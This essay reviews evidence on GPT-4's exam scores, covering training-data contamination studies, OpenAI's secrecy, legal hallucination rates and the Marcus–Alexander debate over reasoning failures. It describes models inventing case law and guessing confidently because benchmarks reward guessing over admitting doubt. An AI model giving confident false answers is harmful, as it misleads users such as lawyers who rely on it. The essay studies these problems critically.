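Arora, Singh and Mausam (2023), in *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?*, tested GPT-4 on JEE Advanced, the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They used 515 problems from 2016 to 2023, leaving out any with diagrams. The organizers released the 2023 exam on 4 June 2023, so it could not have been in the training data of a model released in March. GPT-4 answered each question eight times, and the researchers combined the answers by vote. GPT-4 scored 0.338 on the 2023 questions and 0.396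 on the rest, where 1 is a perfect score.

Contamination could explain the drop, but with only 65 usable questions from 2023, a gap of 0.058 could easily be chance. Arora and colleagues also noted that some earlier papers, such as the one from 2017, were easier. They searched for the older problems online and tested whether GPT-4 could complete the wording from the opening lines, and these checks suggested contamination of about 6%. They estimated that GPT-4's marks on the 2023 paper would put it between the 80th and 90th percentiles of candidates. For this estimate, they assumed that the questions with diagrams were as hard as the others and used a method that made GPT-4 skip options it was unsure of.

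Another test used Polish exams for doctors who want to qualify as specialists. Poland's medical chamber published the exams on 3 April 2023, in compressed files that kept the questions and answers apart. In *GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations*, Pokrywka, Kaczmarek and Gorzelańczyk (2024) tested GPT-4 on exams from 2018 to 2020, each with 120 multiple-choice questions and a pass mark of 60%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which had the same September 2021 cutoff, passed 184 of the 297 exams. GPT-3.5 passed none.

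These exams are good evidence because they are numerous, specialized and not in English. But the questions were older than the cutoff, and Pokrywka and colleagues acknowledged that doctors may have discussed some of them online before the official release. GPT-4 passed every exam in family medicine and internal medicine but failed every one in orthodontics and several other branches of dentistry.

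The most careful comparison concerned the arithmetic problems that OpenAI had added to GPT-4's training. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM-8K, without help from any language model. They matched the new problems to the old ones for the number of steps and the size of the answers. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

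Some models did up to eight percentage points worse on the new problems, but GPT-4 scored 91.1% on the old set and 92.3% on the new one. The new set may have been slightly easier, since people finished an average of 4.4 of its problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.1 from the old set. Even so, there is no sign that GPT-4 was reciting answers. It may still have benefited from practice, because the new problems were written to imitate a type that OpenAI had trained it on.

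Contamination clearly helped GPT-4 on old programming problems, while tests in other subjects found little or no drop on new questions. One plausible reason is that memory matters most when a model cannot work out the answer. Having seen a problem before added little in school arithmetic, which GPT-4 could do anyway, but a memorized solution let it pass contest programming problems it would otherwise have failed.

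### Whether outsiders needed the training data

Marcus argued that without the training data, scientists could not properly test claims about GPT-4's reasoning. This is too strong as a general claim. He and Narayanan and Kapoor found evidence of memorization the month GPT-4 was released, using only the model, problems with known dates and OpenAI's published training cutoff. New questions can show whether a model has an ability even if nobody knows what it was trained on.

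But the methods that work without the training data are slow, costly and limited, whereas OpenAI could search its own data for any question. The Codeforces test needed a large supply of similar problems from before and after the cutoff, which most exams don't offer. JEE Advanced 2023 didn't take place until almost three months after GPT-4's release. Scale AI spent about $180,000 on having people write and check the new arithmetic problems.

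Testing a model on new questions also cannot show how it earned an old score. Zhang and colleagues found that the leading models did equally well on old and new problems, and they considered two explanations. The models might have learned to reason well enough that contamination no longer mattered, or their developers might have been better at keeping test questions out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues leaned towards the first but wrote that it was "impossible to know for certain without looking at the training set". Marcus was right about this narrower question, because outsiders could test GPT-4 on new problems but could not check how much of its LSAT or SAT score came from questions it had already seen.

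OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for secrecy. Competition is a believable reason for not publishing the whole dataset, since rivals could copy the choices that went into it, but a weaker reason for refusing an outside audit of contamination. An auditor could have searched the dataset for exam questions under a confidentiality agreement and published only the results. OpenAI could also have listed the flagged questions instead of giving percentages. Neither step would have shown a competitor how to build GPT-4 or made the model more dangerous. OpenAI said it was committed to independent auditing, but its report does not mention an outside check of the exam questions.

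Marcus also worried that OpenAI was adding researchers' own test questions to its training data. Under a policy introduced on 1 March 2023, OpenAI did not train on what customers sent through its programming interface unless they agreed, but it could still train on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opted out. Researchers could therefore largely avoid the risk by using the programming interface, if they trusted OpenAI to follow its policy. Zhang and colleagues sent their problems to commercial models this way, and kept a few back in case the rest leaked.

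Companies have not become much more open about training data since then. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a survey by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers out of 100 for what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

The European Union's AI Act now requires developers of general-purpose models released since August 2025 to publish a summary of the content they used for training. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The official template covers the main types of data and the most heavily used websites. Such a summary could show that a developer had collected text from Codeforces, but not whether a particular exam question was in the data.

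## Whether high exam scores went with reliable answers

In March 2023, OpenAI and Marcus agreed that GPT-4 made things up, but disagreed about how much this mattered and whether bigger models would fix it. OpenAI warned that it might be best to avoid some high-stakes uses. It also reported that GPT-4's factual accuracy was 19 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5's on nine sets of questions designed to provoke mistakes. The tests were internal, so outsiders could not check the figure.

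OpenAI also used a public test, TruthfulQA, which pairs each question with tempting false answers. One question asks for the surname of a rock singer named Elvis who is the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the answer is Perkins. GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5 before the human-feedback stage of its training, and much better after it.

The same later training worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives an answer an 80% chance of being right, it is right about 80% of the time. OpenAI checked this on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. GPT-4's confidence matched its accuracy closely after pre-training, but much less closely after the human-feedback stage. The exam scores barely changed between the two stages, and they could not have shown the decline in calibration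 because multiple-choice questions are marked only on whether the answer is correct.

### What a bar exam measures in a machine

In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that exams written for people lack construct validity when a model takes them, a point they credited to the linguist Emily Bender. A test has construct validity if it measures the intended ability in the group that takes it. When a person passes the bar exam, examiners assume that she can also read an unfamiliar case or work out how an old rule applies to a new technology. These skills tend to accompany the ability to pass the exam in people, but need not in a language model.

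Narayanan and Kapoor gave two reasons why a model with high exam scores might still give unreliable answers. A model has seen so many similar questions in training that it can often answer a new one with much shallower reasoning than a person needs. The bar exam also gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which is what language models are best at, and too little to the practical skills lawyers use at work, which are harder to test. GPT-4's bar exam results fit this argument, since its essays ranked well below its multiple-choice answers.

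The argument shows that a high score could be misleading, but not that GPT-4's was. GPT-4 did better on exams than GPT-3.5, and its answers were also more useful on average. OpenAI collected 5,214 prompts from users and showed raters one answer from each model without telling them which was which. The raters preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. But they may have preferred some answers without noticing that they were false. Measuring reliability requires an expert to check each statement, as researchers later did in law.

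### How often GPT-4 was wrong about the law

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested GPT-4 and three commercial research tools on 202 legal questions. Eighty were general research questions, including 20 from a bar exam preparation course. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between courts, 30 were about simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. They registered the questions publicly before testing, so they could not choose questions after seeing which the tools got wrong.

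They marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim. A fourth marker, working only from the written instructions, regraded 48 answers and agreed with the original marks 85.4% of the time.

GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the legal research questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The rate was 17% for Lexis+ AI, 33% for Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and just over 17% for Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI. GPT-4 had to answer from memory, while the commercial tools first search a legal database and then give the model the documents they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation.

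Part of the commercial tools' advantage came from answering less. Ask Practical Law AI refused to answer, or gave no sources, on 62% of the questions. About 46% of its remaining answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% for Westlaw and 21% for Lexis+ AI. Search also introduced errors. When the researchers asked about the notable opinions of Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided.

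Casetext, which had helped to give GPT-4 the bar exam, built legal research software on GPT-4 and advertised that the software "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, bought Casetext for $650 million, and the Westlaw tool that Magesh and colleagues tested appears to run on GPT-4. One of the tool's answers stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed a decision of the US Supreme Court, which is impossible because state courts have no power to do so.

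Magesh and colleagues got the 43% figure by asking an April 2024 version of GPT-4 difficult questions. They told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which would have discouraged it from admitting doubt, and they counted even a long answer as a hallucination if it contained one false statement. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how often GPT-4 misled ordinary users. But hallucination rates were also high on general research questions of the kind that appear on the bar exam. GPT-4's exam result had never implied that the model was reliable, since it got about a quarter of the multiple-choice questions wrong and still beat the average candidate.

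An earlier study by Matthew Dahl and colleagues tested both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on questions about American court cases. LLRX reports that GPT-3.5 hallucinated 69% of the time and GPT-4 58%. This improvement is much smaller than their bar exam results would suggest, since GPT-3.5 clearly failed and GPT-4 passed comfortably. Dahl and colleagues also found that how confident a model sounded had no relation to whether it was right.

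Lawyers can check a model's answers, but this takes time. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024) describes how the law firm Paul Weiss tested an AI product for nearly a year and a half without developing concrete measures of its benefit, because reviewing the output took so much work. An unreliable tool can still be useful for a first draft or a list of places to look, but having to verify every citation reduces the time a lawyer saves.

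### Why good test-takers guess

One explanation for confident errors is that exams reward guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right can expect 0.3 points from guessing and none from answering "I don't know". Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore encourage guessing. Of ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

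They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and taking off points for mistakes to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points, and the model with a 30% chance of being right would lose six points on average by guessing. Some human exams have worked in a similar way, including earlier versions of the SAT and GRE.

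Kalai and colleagues trace the original errors to pre-training. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This may help explain how GPT-4 could pass the bar exam and still invent case law. Textbooks repeat the main rules of contract law many times, while an obscure trial court decision may appear once or not at all. Dahl and colleagues likewise found the fewest hallucinations on Supreme Court cases and the most on details of district court cases.

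The paper, written mostly by OpenAI researchers, rejects the idea that hallucination is inevitable. A system that answered from a database, used a calculator for sums and otherwise said "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would be far less useful than GPT-4. The practical difficulty is to cut errors without refusing too many questions. The theory doesn't show how much of GPT-4's guessing came from benchmark scoring, especially since OpenAI said it had done no specific training for the exams. But it explains why a developer could raise test scores for years without making a model more likely to say it doesn't know.

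### Whether Marcus's examples kept failing

For years, Marcus and his co-author Ernest Davis had illustrated how unreliable language models were with short prompts that the models got wrong. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead."

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in 2022 that such failures didn't last. For his Astral Codex Ten post *My Bet*, he gave a newer version of GPT-3 nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, and it got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. It scored 4.5 out of six on prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed. Alexander wrote that Marcus would find a flaw, a larger model would fix it within a year or two, and Marcus would then find another. He stressed that this proved only that none of Marcus's examples had shown what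 was missing, not that Marcus was wrong about true intelligence.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus replied that developers had fixed some examples but not the general problem. He argued that the models still had no internal picture of how the world works, so anyone who tried could find new failures of the same kinds, in physical, social or practical reasoning. He accepted that a newer model was more likely to get any given example right but saw "zero qualitative change". Davis added that Alexander had retested only prompts the old model got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that the newer model answered worse.

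Davis was right that rerunning only a model's failures can make it seem to improve when it hasn't. A model that gets each prompt right half the time will get about half of its failures right on a second attempt. But this cannot explain GPT-4's results. Soon after its release, a user gave it all 15 prompts from Alexander's post, and it answered every one correctly. A model that was right half the time would do that once in 32,768 attempts. Memorization might have helped, since Marcus had published the prompts before GPT-4's training cutoff, but GPT-4 did just as well when another user reworded a couple of them.

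Marcus had offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to GPT-4. Alexander declined in a second post on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to succeed, but he disputed that such failures showed a permanent limit. He had put the same questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%, and nobody would conclude that the child lacked some essential part of the mind. If each model did better than the last, he saw no reason progress had to stop before human level.

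Both men could therefore be right about the examples, because GPT-4 could solve every old prompt and still fail on new ones. Arkoudas (2023), in *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, called its improvement over GPT-3.5 impressive but concluded from its answers to 21 varied reasoning problems that it cannot reason. A list of chosen failures shows that a weakness exists, but measuring whether it is shrinking takes a fixed set of questions chosen without regard to whether a model had failed them.

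### Marcus's predictions for GPT-4

In December 2022, Marcus made seven predictions about GPT-4 in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4*. He correctly expected it to amaze people and to solve many of the individual problems in earlier tests. His other predictions were more pessimistic.

| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| It will make foolish errors that are hard to foresee | Correct: OpenAI reported simple errors at odds with its broad competence |
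| Its reasoning will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | Correct on reasoning, by OpenAI's own account; the evidence here does not test medical advice |
| Hallucinations will be common, and guardrails too weak or too strict | Correct on hallucinations; OpenAI said users could still get round its safeguards |
| Developers won't be able to connect it reliably to other software | Mixed: companies built products on it, but Westlaw's hallucinated on a third of questions |
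| It won't be a general intelligence able to take on any task | Correct: OpenAI called it less capable than people in many real situations |
| Alignment, making models follow human values, will remain unsolved | Correct: OpenAI reported biases and harmful outputs |
| AGI will need more structure and built-in knowledge, not only scale | Still open |

This is a good record, but most of the predictions were cautious. Marcus gave no error rates, so he might have been counted right whether GPT-4 hallucinated on one question in five or one in a hundred. He also gave OpenAI little credit in advance for partial progress, such as an 82% reduction in GPT-4's tendency to answer forbidden requests compared with GPT-3.5. Alexander, who believed in scaling, also expected GPT-4 to make plenty of mistakes. Their views clearly differ only on the seventh prediction, and Marcus gave the field up to a decade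 to move away from pure scaling.

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Marcus repeated his verdict on GPT-4 almost unchanged in *GPT-5* (2025). He wrote that the new model might be a "moderate quantitative improvement", but that it failed in the same ways as its predecessors in chess, reasoning and vision, and that "hallucinations linger". His evidence was mostly a collection of errors that users had posted within days, which cannot show how often the model failed. He acknowledged that GPT-5 answered several of his own first questions correctly and failed only when he tried images.

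### Reliability and discovery after GPT-4

In his first post on GPT-4, Marcus wrote that people still couldn't reliably use it to guide robots or scientific discovery. That was a reasonable judgement of GPT-4, but it doesn't show what later systems can do. In his 2025 post, Marcus went further and asked how AI could invent new science when it couldn't even report existing science accurately.

But a model can make discoveries without being right every time. In mathematics, a program can check a finished proof line by line, so a system can fail many times as long as one attempt succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, 500 independent attempts would produce at least one valid proof more than 99% of the time. No program can check a legal opinion in this way, and a client usually gets only one answer.

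The gains since GPT-3.5 came from more than scale. Larger pre-training runs probably account for much of GPT-4's improvement on exams, although OpenAI never disclosed the model's size. Training on human feedback made it more truthful on TruthfulQA. Developers later trained models to work through a problem at length before answering, and these reasoning models avoided errors that ordinary models kept making. Kalai and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, miscounted the letter D in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. Marcus was using the free version of ChatGPT when he criticized it for leaving states out of a table of the United States. A critic gave the same task to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, and it listed all 50.

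In a trial with 127 law students, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found that those using an early version of the reasoning model o1 produced better legal analysis but introduced hallucinations, LLRX reports. Students using a tool that searched a legal database had about the same hallucination rate as students working without AI. The trial was close to what Narayanan and Kapoor had asked for in 2023, since it studied people doing professional tasks with the help of AI.

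Search also helped general chatbots. The testing company Vals AI found in 2025 that ChatGPT with web search answered 80% of legal research questions accurately. Specialist legal tools did about as well, and lawyers scored 69%. GPT-4's critics had rarely compared its answers with lawyers' answers to the same questions.

These additions support Marcus's view that scale alone would not be enough. They give weaker support to his remedy, which was to build explicit knowledge and models of the world into the core of the system. Databases and proof checkers are explicit tools of the kind he favoured, but developers attached them to language models. The ability to reason at length came from further training the same kind of model he had called an off-ramp.
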